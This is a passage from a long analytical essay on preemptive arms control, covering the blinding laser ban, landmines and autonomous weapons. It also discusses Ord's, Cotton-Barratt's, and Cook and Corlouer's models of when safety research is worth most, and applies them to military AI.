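The second is mostly speculation about motives. The first and third are more persuasive, but they also support the campaigners. If states lose interest in a ban once they have the weapon, anyone who wants a ban should seek it before then. Anderson would answer that a treaty adopted in ignorance would be a bad one. That is a reason to doubt the treaty's quality, but it doesn't refute the campaigners' claim that the opportunity for a ban comes before states have the weapon.

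The first explanation also depends on autonomous weapons remaining difficult to build. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers predicted the opposite in an open letter of July 2015, which Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* cites. They expected the weapons to need no costly or rare materials and to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". If they were right, then by Anderson's reasoning support for a treaty should shrink as more states learn to make the weapons.

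### Blinding lasers, from science fiction to the arms fair

Human Rights Watch wrote *Precedent for Preemption* to persuade members of the CCW to ban autonomous weapons preemptively, as they had done in 1995 with lasers designed to blind people. The laser ban is the best modern example of an early ban, but its history doesn't support a simple rule that earlier is better.

Laser beams are so damaging to the eye because the eye focuses them on the retina. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, explains that visible and near-infrared beams pass easily through the cornea and lens, and that binoculars increase the danger by collecting more light. Ordinary tank rangefinders use the same part of the spectrum and can also blind. A ban therefore had to distinguish blinding weapons from very similar equipment that armies intended to keep.

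Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Delegates in the 1970s classed the lasers as future weapons. Rosert and Sauer (2020) explain in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* that this made the lasers seem a less urgent problem than napalm, which had already done terrible harm.

In 1986, Sweden tried again to have blinding laser weapons banned, this time with Switzerland at an international Red Cross conference. Louise Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the effort to ban them, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few states interested in the weapons opposed the idea, while the great majority knew nothing of the work under way and thought such weapons were science fiction.

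The great majority of the diplomats were wrong to think they were early, because engineers had already been working on laser weapons for ten years. Peters dates the first American contracts for these weapons, meant for attack helicopters, to 1975 and 1976.

The United States sent two laser weapons, Stingray and Dazer, to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them, according to Human Rights Watch. Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, reports that a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded an American soldier in that war, and that the ICRC counted him among the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon. Yet the ICRC, in a press release in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), says that states outlawed the weapon before anyone deployed it on the battlefield. The two accounts are compatible if the flash came from a rangefinder rather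 than a weapon, but this may not have been quite as clear a case of a ban before use as the ban's admirers suggest.

### What changed in 1995

The ICRC began studying the subject after the 1986 conference and held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Opponents of regulation said it was better to blind a soldier than to kill him, and that blindness was no worse than other wounds. Experts at the third meeting examined that claim by reviewing battlefield injuries and the psychological effects of different disabilities. Most participants at the fourth meeting favoured a new protocol to the CCW. Governments remained hesitant, partly because a few wanted the weapons and the rest saw no urgency.

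In January 1995, when government experts met to prepare for the CCW's review conference, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers. Only the United States opposed having one at all. Its opposition would have been enough to stop the protocol, since the conference was likely to require consensus.

Then two laser weapons came close to the market. At an arms fair in South-East Asia in the spring of 1995, the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser and stated that its purpose was to injure enemy soldiers' eyes. In the United States, manufacturers were about to produce a rifle-mounted laser for the Army that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. The Army said the laser was for use against optical equipment, but did not rule out using it on people.

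Supporters of a ban found this discouraging at first, but Doswald-Beck writes that it helped them by "eliminating a certain indifference" in ministries that had assumed such weapons were far off, if they came at all. It also made the danger of proliferation concrete. The ICRC told the conference that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Experts at its 1991 meeting had estimated that rich countries would keep the weapon to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. According to Human Rights Watch, this kind of reasoning helped convince militaries that they would be better off if nobody had blinding lasers than if everybody did.

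American policy changed for more specific reasons. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published a report on the American laser programmes. Doswald-Beck says the report, the press comment on it and further contacts by the ICRC prompted a high-level Pentagon study. At the end of July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, in support of a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened, Perry prohibited lasers designed to blind permanently and backed the negotiations. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October.

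The weapons' approach was therefore only one cause of the agreement on lasers, along with a campaign, Congress and the lucky timing of the conference. Governments had called the conference to deal with landmines, and only persistent Swedish pressure had kept open the possibility of a new protocol. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records that the conference finished its work on lasers but not on landmines. Because so many causes came within a few months, nobody can say how much the arms fair contributed by itself.

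Still, this history counts against "the earlier the better". Sweden's proposals failed while the weapon seemed remote, and a ban succeeded when people could see it in a sales leaflet. *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2019 post on an ICRC blog that doesn't state official ICRC policy, draws on this history to argue that the best chance for a ban comes at the point of "viability", when states expect a battle-ready weapon very soon but no army has used it. The post argues that states don't care enough before then, and that some of them depend on the weapon afterwards.

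The early work was still useful. The failed proposal of 1986 drew the ICRC's attention to lasers, and the expert meetings produced the medical evidence that campaigners later used. If they had waited for the Norinco leaflet before starting, they would have had about six months to gather the evidence, draft a text and win over governments.

The advice is harder to apply to autonomous weapons than to laser weapons. A laser rifle on display at an arms fair is recognisably a new weapon. If Anderson and Waxman are right that autonomy will develop in small steps, it may never have such a clear moment, because each new version will look much like the last. The blog post concedes that nobody can predict the moment with confidence.

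### Why the laser ban held

The protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with corrective lenses, as the ICRC summarises it. Armies kept their rangefinders and the lasers that guide bombs, and a soldier who accidentally blinds somebody with one of these doesn't break the rule. The ICRC had wanted to ban blinding as a method of warfare, whatever device was used. Several governments refused, and a few of the states most concerned settled the crucial wording among themselves. Other governments complained that the result was weaker than they wanted.

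Within three weeks, on 1 November 1995, a legal memorandum for the US Army claimed that the protocol's already narrow rule prohibited only the mass blinding of soldiers, so that blinding individuals remained lawful. Peters reports that Perry rejected this reading in May 1996.

The ban on blinding lasers nonetheless has a very good record. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), by the American law professor Rebecca Crootof, reported that no signatory had ever violated it and no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch suggests that stigma may have restrained even states outside the treaty. Crootof gives more weight to how little armies had to give up. They can often achieve the same purpose with "dazzlers", which blind temporarily.

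Some people did want the weapon. The United States had spent two decades developing it, and the Army memorandum shows that at least one military lawyer hoped to keep the option open. But when Perry gave it up, he kept every other military use of lasers, and a state asked to give up autonomy in weapons might not be able to keep as much.

### Whether lasers are a good guide

Crootof made that objection within weeks of *Precedent for Preemption*. Drawing on her own historical study and a similar one by Sean Watts, she listed twelve features that make a ban on a weapon more likely to succeed. For example, a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon is ineffective or causes needless suffering, if armies have a substitute for it, if people understand its effects, and if others can detect violations. Blinding lasers had many of the twelve features. She found that only the engagement of campaigners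 clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. She thought these weapons had more in common with crossbows and submarines, which states had failed to ban.

*Precedent for Preemption* had acknowledged that autonomous weapons would change warfare far more than lasers could have, and argued that this made a ban more urgent. Crootof replied that it had not considered how this affects states' willingness to give the weapons up. She is right that urgency and feasibility are separate questions, and a ban on a weapon that transforms war is urgent but hard to achieve. Her list is a rough guide, since it comes from a few historical cases and several of the features overlap. For instance, a state loses little by giving up an ineffective weapon, even without a substitute.

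Crootof and Human Rights Watch also disagreed about whether a ban would still come before the weapons existed. Human Rights Watch said in 2015 that fully autonomous weapons did not exist but were "years, not decades, away". Crootof said that states were already using autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch meant weapons without meaningful human control, whereas Crootof included any weapon that can select and attack targets independently. A ban using her definition would have required armies to give up equipment they already had.

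Crootof favoured regulating the weapons through a framework treaty, with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation, because states will sometimes regulate what they refuse to prohibit, as they did with nuclear weapons.

### Lasers, landmines and human control

Rosert and Sauer made a fuller comparison by adding anti-personnel landmines, which states banned in 1997 after more than a century of use. They wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons and thought the campaign was copying methods that didn't suit the subject. The main contrasts, with autonomous weapons as they stood in 2020, are these:

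| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | About to go into production | In wide use | A few in use, many more possible |
| Typical injury | Blindness | Lost limbs | None of their own |
| Main legal argument | Unnecessary suffering of soldiers | Harm to civilians | Harm to civilians, which better technology might reduce |
| Leading governments | Sweden and France | Canada | None |
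| Forum | CCW, by consensus | Separate talks, with a two-thirds vote if needed | CCW, by consensus |

The landmine case weakens the claim that a ban must come early. Armies considered mines lawful and indispensable, but campaigners still turned many governments against them, using hospital data and photographs of victims. Rosert and Sauer write that the treaty has almost completely halted the use, production and trade of these mines. However, China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations, and the evidence that persuaded other governments came from the many people mines had already maimed.

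Campaigners against autonomous weapons lacked the advantages of either case. A bullet makes the same wound whether a person or a computer aimed it, so they had no characteristic injury to show. An autonomous weapon may also look just like a remotely controlled one. The phrase "killer robots" attracted attention, but it made the subject sound like science fiction, and opponents used this to argue that the talks were premature. Sweden had met the same reaction in 1986.

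Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon rather than a category of weapon, and one machine may have more of it for some tasks than for others. Rosert and Sauer therefore advised campaigners to ask for a legal duty to keep weapons under meaningful human control instead of a ban on a class of machines. They also wanted campaigners to put less emphasis on the machines' inability to recognise civilians, which technical progress might fix, and more on the affront to human dignity when a machine decides who dies. Thirty states supported a ban at the time, too few for separate talks to have much hope of success, so Rosert and Sauer suggested that the CCW adopt majority voting.

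Their comparison can't show which features a failed campaign would have lacked, or which of them mattered most, because both historical campaigns succeeded. They partly acknowledge this limit.

The proposal on human control eases one half of the Collingridge dilemma, because a duty that applies to people can stay the same while machines change. Anderson had objected to the idea before the proposal was made. If "meaningful human control" only requires attackers to distinguish civilians and avoid excessive harm, he wrote, existing law already covers it. If it requires a person's involvement regardless of the results, it could forbid the weapon that would do the least harm. The second reading raises a moral disagreement that waiting for better machines would only intensify.

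A duty of control also leaves states to decide how much control is enough. A person with a few seconds to veto a missile interception has some control, and so does a commander who sends a drone into an area for an hour. Diplomats could agree on the duty before the weapons exist, but to settle cases like these they would need to know how fast each weapon acts, where it operates and what its operator can see.

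## 2014 to 2022: models of when safety research is worth most

Facts about a weapon's speed, its surroundings and its operator's view come from research, and somebody has to decide when to start that research. The detailed theory of when to start concerns existential risk, the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. It was developed mainly with advanced AI in mind, not autonomous weapons, so its conclusions need a separate test before anyone uses them to plan weapons research.

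### Overpopulation on Mars

In February 2015 a journalist asked Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, about warnings that AI might wipe out humanity. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng answered that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but it was so far away that he didn't "know how to productively work on that".

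Despite its headline, the interview was about machines that turn against people rather than about weapons. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that Ng used the same comparison for "killer robots" a year later. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) contrasted his remark with an open letter in which 116 technology leaders urged the UN to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Whatever its merits for hostile AI, the comparison doesn't suit weapons, because nobody lived on Mars in 2015, whereas American forces had already used the Patriot missile system's automatic mode in two wars.

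Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, disagreed with Ng. In *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017), he said it was as if people were spending billions on moving humanity to Mars "with no plan for what to breathe". His reply was about AI that surpasses human abilities, though he also campaigned against autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer* (2015), published in *Science*, reported that he had raised the danger of AI-controlled weapons at a UN meeting in Geneva that April.

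Russell gave a fuller answer in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that the right time to start depends on how long the preparations take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If a danger arrives in year *T* and preparing for it takes *D* years, people must start by *T* − *D*. His example was a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on it, because nobody could say beforehand how long the work would take.

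This answers Ng's point about distance but not his point about productive work. Astronomers who find an asteroid can measure its orbit and estimate its size, so engineers know what they have to deflect, but in 2015 nobody knew how a machine with superhuman abilities would work. Russell's rule also gives no starting date unless somebody can put a limit on *D*. *Russell’s Human Compatible*, a review of his book, says that the size of the task leads him to insist on starting now, "even eighty years in advance". A proper answer to Ng depends on what early research is worth when researchers may be wrong about the problem.

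### Ord's reasons to wait and to start

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord took up that question in July 2014, before Ng's interview, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. The reason he gave for waiting was nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help.

Ord imagined a researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that AI wasn't the greatest risk, that she worked on an unimportant part of it, that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation would have helped more. She couldn't have known any of this, but waiting would have reduced the risk of wasting her work. Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

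Some kinds of work gain value from an early start:

- **Course setting** means finding out whether an effort is going in the wrong direction and correcting it. The earlier the correction, the less work goes to waste.
- **Self-improvement** covers training, better organisation and political influence. A person who gets a degree at 22 has longer to use it than one who gets it at 50.
- **Growth** means using labour now to obtain more labour later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thought an hour of early recruitment could well lead to a hundred hours of later work. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
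- **Serial depth** is the number of research steps that must follow one another. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are.

Ord was least sure about serial depth. The business examples he knew suggested a lead of a couple of years at most, which would hardly justify starting decades ahead. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), he gave an example from arms control that suggests a longer lead. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their bomber fleets in a way each could verify, and eventually somebody proposed cutting the aircraft in half with a huge saw, in view of the other side's spy planes. Ord argued that people come up with such ideas only after thinking about a problem for a long time.

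He concluded that, over the next decade, people trying to reduce existential risk should put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most specific research to the decades after that. He had a long period in mind because AI experts in a recent survey had given a median date of 2040 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, and leading researchers had given 2050.

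Ord thought some specific research was worth doing early because it might show whether a risk was real, earn the subject academic respect, or sustain a movement that would otherwise have nothing concrete to show. He regarded these as exceptions that served the other purposes, but they could cover a lot of research. A field recruits researchers by giving them problems to work on, so in practice nobody can build the capacity first and do the research later.

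### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Ord's plan depends on having decades to carry it out. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) asked what should change if nobody knows when the threat will come. Only people working now can do anything about a danger that arrives in ten years, while many others will have a chance to work on one that arrives in fifty. Each extra person may therefore make more difference to the earlier danger, because fewer people will have worked on it by the time it arrives.

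Cotton-Barratt, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned this into two simple models. He compared the safety problem if roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years (*S*, for soon) with the problem if it arrives in 20 to 70 years (*L*, for later). He left out the possibility that it arrives after that or never, because current work would then matter less.

The first model measures the direct value of research. For either problem *X*, the expected value *v(X)* of one extra unit of work is

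$$v(X) = p(X) \times m(X)$$

where *p(X)* is the probability that people will face the problem and *m(X)* is the probability that the extra unit will solve it.

Nobody can estimate *m(X)* directly without knowing how difficult the problem is, and it might take a hundred researcher-years or a hundred thousand. Cotton-Barratt therefore assumed that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work, so every doubling of the work adds the same amount to that chance. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so an extra year is worth ten times as much at 100 as at 1,000. In general, an extra unit of work is worth 1/*r(X)*, where *r(X)* is all the relevant work that people will have done by the time they need a solution.

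He then multiplied by *n(X)*, the relevance of work done now, to allow for Ord's nearsightedness. This makes *m(X)* proportional to *n(X)*/*r(X)*, and dividing the value of soon work by the value of later work gives

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

If the answer is above 1, the extra unit should go to the soon problem.

This model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt thought that was wrong, so his second model goes to the opposite extreme. Here the work on each problem grows exponentially because existing work attracts more. If somebody raises the total ever done by 1 percent now, it will still be 1 percent higher whenever the AI arrives. With logarithmic returns, a 1 percent increase is worth the same at any date, so the arrival date drops out of the calculation. What matters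 is how large an extra unit is compared with *h(X)*, the work people have done on the problem so far:

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{h(L)}{h(S)}$$

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at his institute for estimates of the four ratios:

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p(S)/p(L)* | Probability of facing the soon problem against the later one | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
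| *n(S)/n(L)* | Relevance of present work to the soon problem against the later one | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| *r(L)/r(S)* | Total work the later problem will receive against the soon one | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| *h(L)/h(S)* | Work to date on the later problem against the soon one | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the median values, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work is worth about three times as much on the problem of AI arriving soon as on the problem of AI arriving later, even though later arrival is four to five times as likely. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so an extra unit is worth about 1.5 times as much on the later problem.

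With the other medians fixed, soon work breaks even when *p(S)/p(L)* is 1/15 (about 0.07) in the first model and 1/3 (about 0.33) in the growth model. The median estimate of 0.22 falls between these values, so the models disagree. They would agree if early arrival were a little more likely or much less likely. If soon and later arrival were equally likely, the results would be 15 and 3 respectively, and both models would favour soon work.

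### How much the numbers can bear

The inputs were colleagues' guesses. Eight people estimated the probabilities after a discussion, and five estimated each of the other ratios without one. In the first model, combining the lowest estimates gives about 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. No one person necessarily held either set of estimates, but Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one colleague's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion.

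The result also depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns, which Cotton-Barratt warned "was doing quite a bit of work". If the value of an extra unit of work fell only with the square root of the total work, the factor of 10 would shrink to about 3.2, and the first model's answer would drop from 3.3 to about 1.0.

He concluded that soon and later work were probably of similar value, meaning that neither was hundreds of times better, and that people should perhaps give more attention to early arrival. He also suspected that researchers avoid early scenarios because they hate to look silly. If someone prepares for an event with a 1 percent chance, then 99 times out of 100 it won't happen, and afterwards the chance will seem to have been zero.

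The estimate of 0.22 now looks much too low. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in 2026, Ord put his median date for AI that transforms the world at 2038, with an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years away. Those figures imply at least a 50 percent chance that it arrives within 20 years and at most a 40 percent chance that it arrives in 20 to 70 years. The ratio is therefore at least 1.25, well above both break-even points. Ord's "transformative" AI isn't quite the same as Cotton-Barratt's human-level AI, but the difference is unlikely to explain so large a change.

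Putting 1.25 into the formulas without changing the other numbers would still be wrong. Ord thinks people working on the dangers of AI already concentrate heavily on early arrival, perhaps too heavily. If so, early scenarios are less neglected than they were, and the 10 and the 3 should be lowered too.

### The 2022 spending model

Cotton-Barratt compared two uses for one extra unit of work. Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled how quickly a funder should spend a whole fortune on making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published their model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*.

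Each year, the funder in the model divides the money between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Savings earn interest. Research and influence accumulate but also lose value with time, and together they determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve: it rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as preparedness increases. The funder chooses the spending plan that makes this quantity as large as possible:

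$$U = \int_0^\infty Q(t)\,p(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt$$

Here *p(t)* is the probability density for AGI arriving at time *t*, and *Q(t)* is the chance of success if it arrives then. The last term discounts later success at a rate *d* of 2 percent a year, because another catastrophe might make the work irrelevant first.

In most cases the best plan was to spend 5 to 35 percent of the money each year during the 2020s, when funders were spending at most 3 percent. The best rate was highest when the median arrival date for AGI was 2030 and safety was hard. With a median of 2050 and hard safety, it was about 5 or 6 percent. A harder problem called for faster spending if AGI was near and slower spending if it was far off. A funder with decades to spare may do better to save until there is enough money to reach the level where extra spending makes a large difference.

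Much of the case against leaving all the research to the end rests on Cook and Corlouer's guess that doubling a year's research budget produces only 1.23 times as much research. By the same formula, a funder who spends ten years' budget in a single year gets about twice one year's research, while spreading the money over ten years produces about ten times as much, before any loss of value. This captures some of what Ord meant by serial depth, although it is an assumption about cost rather than a finding about how research proceeds.

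They also tested "serial research", in which each advance makes the next more expensive. The best plan again involved faster spending than in their standard case, but this was also true when advances made research cheaper. They had not expected the serial result and left it for later work, so it gives Ord's argument little support.

The value of the best plan rose by 36 percent if the funder learned six months ahead that AGI was coming and could still spend a tenth of the money. It rose by 56 percent with a year's warning and a fifth of the money available. Surprisingly, the best plan involved more spending beforehand when there was the prospect of a warning. This may be because Cook and Corlouer assumed that last-minute money buys very little new research, but that earlier research makes the last-minute work more productive.

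The model has about 40 inputs. Cook guessed their values and said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The guesses were fragile. For example, more than half of the wealth behind the estimate of available money belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the month after publication. Later that month Cook added a simulation that varied nearly all the inputs and let the savings shrink as well as grow. The best constant spending rate was then 4 to 6 percent a year, far below 35 percent but still above what funders were spending.

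Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that experienced people who can start at once should concentrate on early arrival, while funders should plan for dates closer to 2035, because large sums take time to turn into useful projects. Its two estimators admit they might have reached a different ranking on another day, so the paper is more an argument about what to consider than a result.

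### Weapons arrive in steps

All these models treat the arrival of AI as one event. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* asked whether he was assuming a sudden arrival and ignoring signposts along the way. The question matters even more for weapons.

Anderson and Waxman imagined a scouting robot that at first asks a person before it fires and in a later version fires without asking. *S* is the safety problem of the first version and *L* that of the second. In Cotton-Barratt's models, AI arrives either soon or later, so raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. But an army can face both problems, and it will rarely field the second version without having fielded the first. The ratio *p(S)/p(L)* is then at least 1, which is above both of his break-even points. This doesn't show that work on *S* is 15 or even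 3 times as valuable as work on *L*, because the other inputs were guesses about AI research in 2015.

Work on the first version may also help with the second. If engineers learn how the robot's camera behaves in smoke, they can reuse most of that knowledge. Suppose a unit of work on the first version does a fraction *k* as much for the second as a unit aimed directly at the second, and work on the second does nothing for the first. The ratio then rises by *k*. Even with Cotton-Barratt's ratio of 0.66, work on the first version would break even if about a third of its usefulness carried over. He had treated work on the two problems as independent and called this assumption unrealistic, though he wasn't sure which way the error went. For successive versions of one weapon, the assumption probably leads the models to undervalue early work.

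Safety research can still help after a weapon is first used, as the nuclear locks did, whereas research that comes after human extinction is worthless. A late start also does harm that the models leave out. They treat the outcome as a single success or failure, but a faulty weapon may kill a few people at a time for years.

Each version could serve as a warning about the next, as in the spending model. But Cook and Corlouer's funder knows for certain when the warning has come, whereas an army that adds autonomy through software updates may never reach a point that everyone recognises as the warning.

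### An enemy changes the problem

An enemy changes its behaviour in response to research, unlike the nitrogen nuclei that Konopinski studied. If engineers teach a targeting system to recognise a school bus under one disguise, the enemy can try another, and may choose it by studying the fix.

Some early research loses its value quickly. Cook and Corlouer guessed that AI safety research loses about 3 percent of its value a year, which leaves 74 percent after ten years. They guessed 25 percent a year for influence over developers. If a defence against a particular deception lost value at the same rate as influence over developers, only 8 percent would remain after ten years. These models include no measured rate for weapons, and the real rate must vary greatly with the enemy and the weapon.

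An enemy's adaptation also weakens Ord's reason to wait. He expected the threat to become clearer as it came closer, so that researchers could eventually fit their work to its final form. But weapons keep changing during a war, and researchers who wait until they understand the enemy's methods may find that those methods have changed again before they finish. Methods for finding new deceptions and retesting a system quickly should stay useful longer than any single fix.

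### When better research means more use

In Ord's and Cotton-Barratt's accounts, safety research may be wasted but doesn't make the danger worse. Cook and Corlouer assume that spending on safety doesn't affect when AGI arrives or how capable it is, though they acknowledge that such spending might speed up investment in AI. They expect these simplifications to matter little for AI, except perhaps when AGI is far off.

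For weapons they matter a great deal, because an army is more willing to use a weapon that works. A technical fix for the Patriot's brittle automatic mode would have made it safer, but might also have led the Army to drop its early instruction not to use it. This can happen even if the research doesn't make the weapon more respectable in public, as long as a commander reads the test results.

If better sensors halved the number of civilians a drone kills by mistake on each mission, and commanders then flew three times as many missions, deaths by mistake would rise by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). In Cotton-Barratt's notation, *m(X)* for the sensor research would be negative if the aim were to reduce those deaths. Arkin could reply that the extra missions might replace attacks by soldiers who would have killed more people. Testing this would require an estimate of what the army would otherwise have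 done, which none of the models includes.

Reliability research can also bring forward the date when an army fields the weapon, which leaves less time to set rules and do other safety work. A funder therefore can't assume that the date is independent of the research.

### What still applies to weapons

Ord's preference for general-purpose work at an early stage still makes sense despite these differences. People who know how to test automated systems can examine one version after another, and they can reuse a test range crowded with friendly aircraft and civilian vehicles. Both the testers and the range remain useful when the enemy changes tactics. Work on the weaknesses of a particular sensor usually has to wait for a prototype, but designers can use general methods while the weapon is still a concept.

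Serial depth is a good reason to begin work on verification early. To make a limit on autonomy checkable, researchers first have to find something an inspector could observe, then test whether a state could fake it. Diplomats can ask rival governments to accept it only after that. Adding people speeds up each step but doesn't change the order. The work may also need an idea as unusual as sawing bombers in two, because photographs from a spy plane could show a bomber in pieces but can't show whether a drone's software requires a person's approval before an attack.

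Cotton-Barratt's argument about neglect applies to weapons, though his multipliers don't. A danger that will arrive before many people have studied it may deserve more research than its probability alone would justify. This is a reason to study the crude systems likely to reach armed forces first, even if more advanced ones make better research problems. The percentages from the spending model don't apply to weapons either, because they depend on one fund's assumed size, growth and purpose.

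The models are less useful for choosing between kinds of safety research, because they don't distinguish work that can keep a weapon out of service from work that makes it easier to field. For example, if a weapon fails a realistic test, officials have a reason to hold it back, provided that somebody has the authority to do so, but passing may persuade an army to use the weapon in places where it previously would not have risked it.

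## 2015 to 2026: from forecast weapons to weapons in use

Planning when to start work on a danger requires an estimate of when it will arrive. The best-known forecast for autonomous weapons is in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), whose signatories wrote that deploying such weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", in practice if not in law. The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, announced the letter at an AI conference that July.

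### How the 2015 forecast has held up

The signatories' example of an autonomous weapon was an armed quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, that searches for people who meet set criteria and kills them. They excluded cruise missiles, and drones whose targets a person chooses. By January 2016, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, about 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed. The signatures show how widespread the worry was, but people could sign without working out when such weapons would arrive.

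The signatories predicted that autonomous weapons would be feasible, a weaker claim than that they would be in use, and they were right. By 2021 the Turkish company STM was advertising a quadcopter, the Kargu-2, that it said used machine learning against vehicles and people. If anything, the forecast was late, because Israel's Harpy munition already met the signatories' definition of an autonomous weapon in the 1980s. Their definition was much the same as the ICRC's.

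The signatories also expected the weapons to become as common as Kalashnikovs and to reach terrorists and warlords. The weapons have spread among states. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reports at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then crashes into it. There is less evidence that the weapons have reached criminals and armed groups. KPBS's *Killer robots*, a report on the Geneva talks of November 2026, quotes Anna Hehir as saying that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or make some autonomous weapons, but it includes no example from her. She works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the forecast.

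The signatories thought a global arms race virtually inevitable if any major power pushed ahead, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe something close to one. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to deploy thousands of drones within 18 to 24 months, and China and Russia planned to begin automating their forces on a large scale between 2028 and 2030. Armed forces often fall short of announced plans like these, but rivals still have to take them seriously.

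### One drone under three definitions

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, and the United States has submitted a similar definition to the UN. The Harpy easily meets the ICRC's definition. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's set of documents for students of the laws of war, reprints an article from The Verge by James Vincent that explains how the weapon works. Soldiers launch the Harpy from the ground into an area where it can circle for up to nine hours, searching for the radars of air-defence systems, and it drops onto any it finds. Its endurance matters because crews often switch off their radars to hide from it.

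Another influential definition is much narrower. It requires a weapon to expand its own capabilities beyond human expectations, with nobody intervening. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, object that this leaves out most of the systems that armies have now or will have soon. They also think that the functional definition fails to separate old weapons from those with modern AI. They would apply extra oversight to any military system that meets both of these criteria:

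1. The system can't work without machine learning (software that learns from examples), and this creates risks particular to AI, such as mistaking targets or performing badly in unfamiliar surroundings.
2. Machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a person oversees it.

The Kargu-2 drone shows how much the choice of definition matters. A soldier can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. Under the functional definition, it is an autonomous weapon only in its automatic mode, because in that mode it picks the target and dives on it.

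The Kargu-2 does not meet the narrow definition in either mode. It searches for the kinds of target its makers trained it to recognise, and there is no public sign that it learns new abilities on its own. Retraining by engineers between missions would count as human intervention. In automatic mode it meets both of the 2025 criteria, because it needs machine learning to recognise a target and then uses lethal force based on that recognition.

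Other systems come out differently:

| System | Functional definition | Narrow definition | The two criteria of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Yes | No | No, as its simple tracking needs no machine learning |
| Kargu-2, flown by hand | No | No | Only if its software advises the pilot |
| Kargu-2, automatic mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drone that finishes an attack on a target its operator marked | No | No | Arguable, as the software steers but doesn't choose |
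| Software that recommends people as targets | No | No | Yes, if it relies on machine learning |

The danger is at least forty years old under the functional definition but has not begun under the narrow one. It may never begin, since armies have little use for a weapon whose abilities surprise them. A ban based on the narrow definition would require governments to give up almost nothing.

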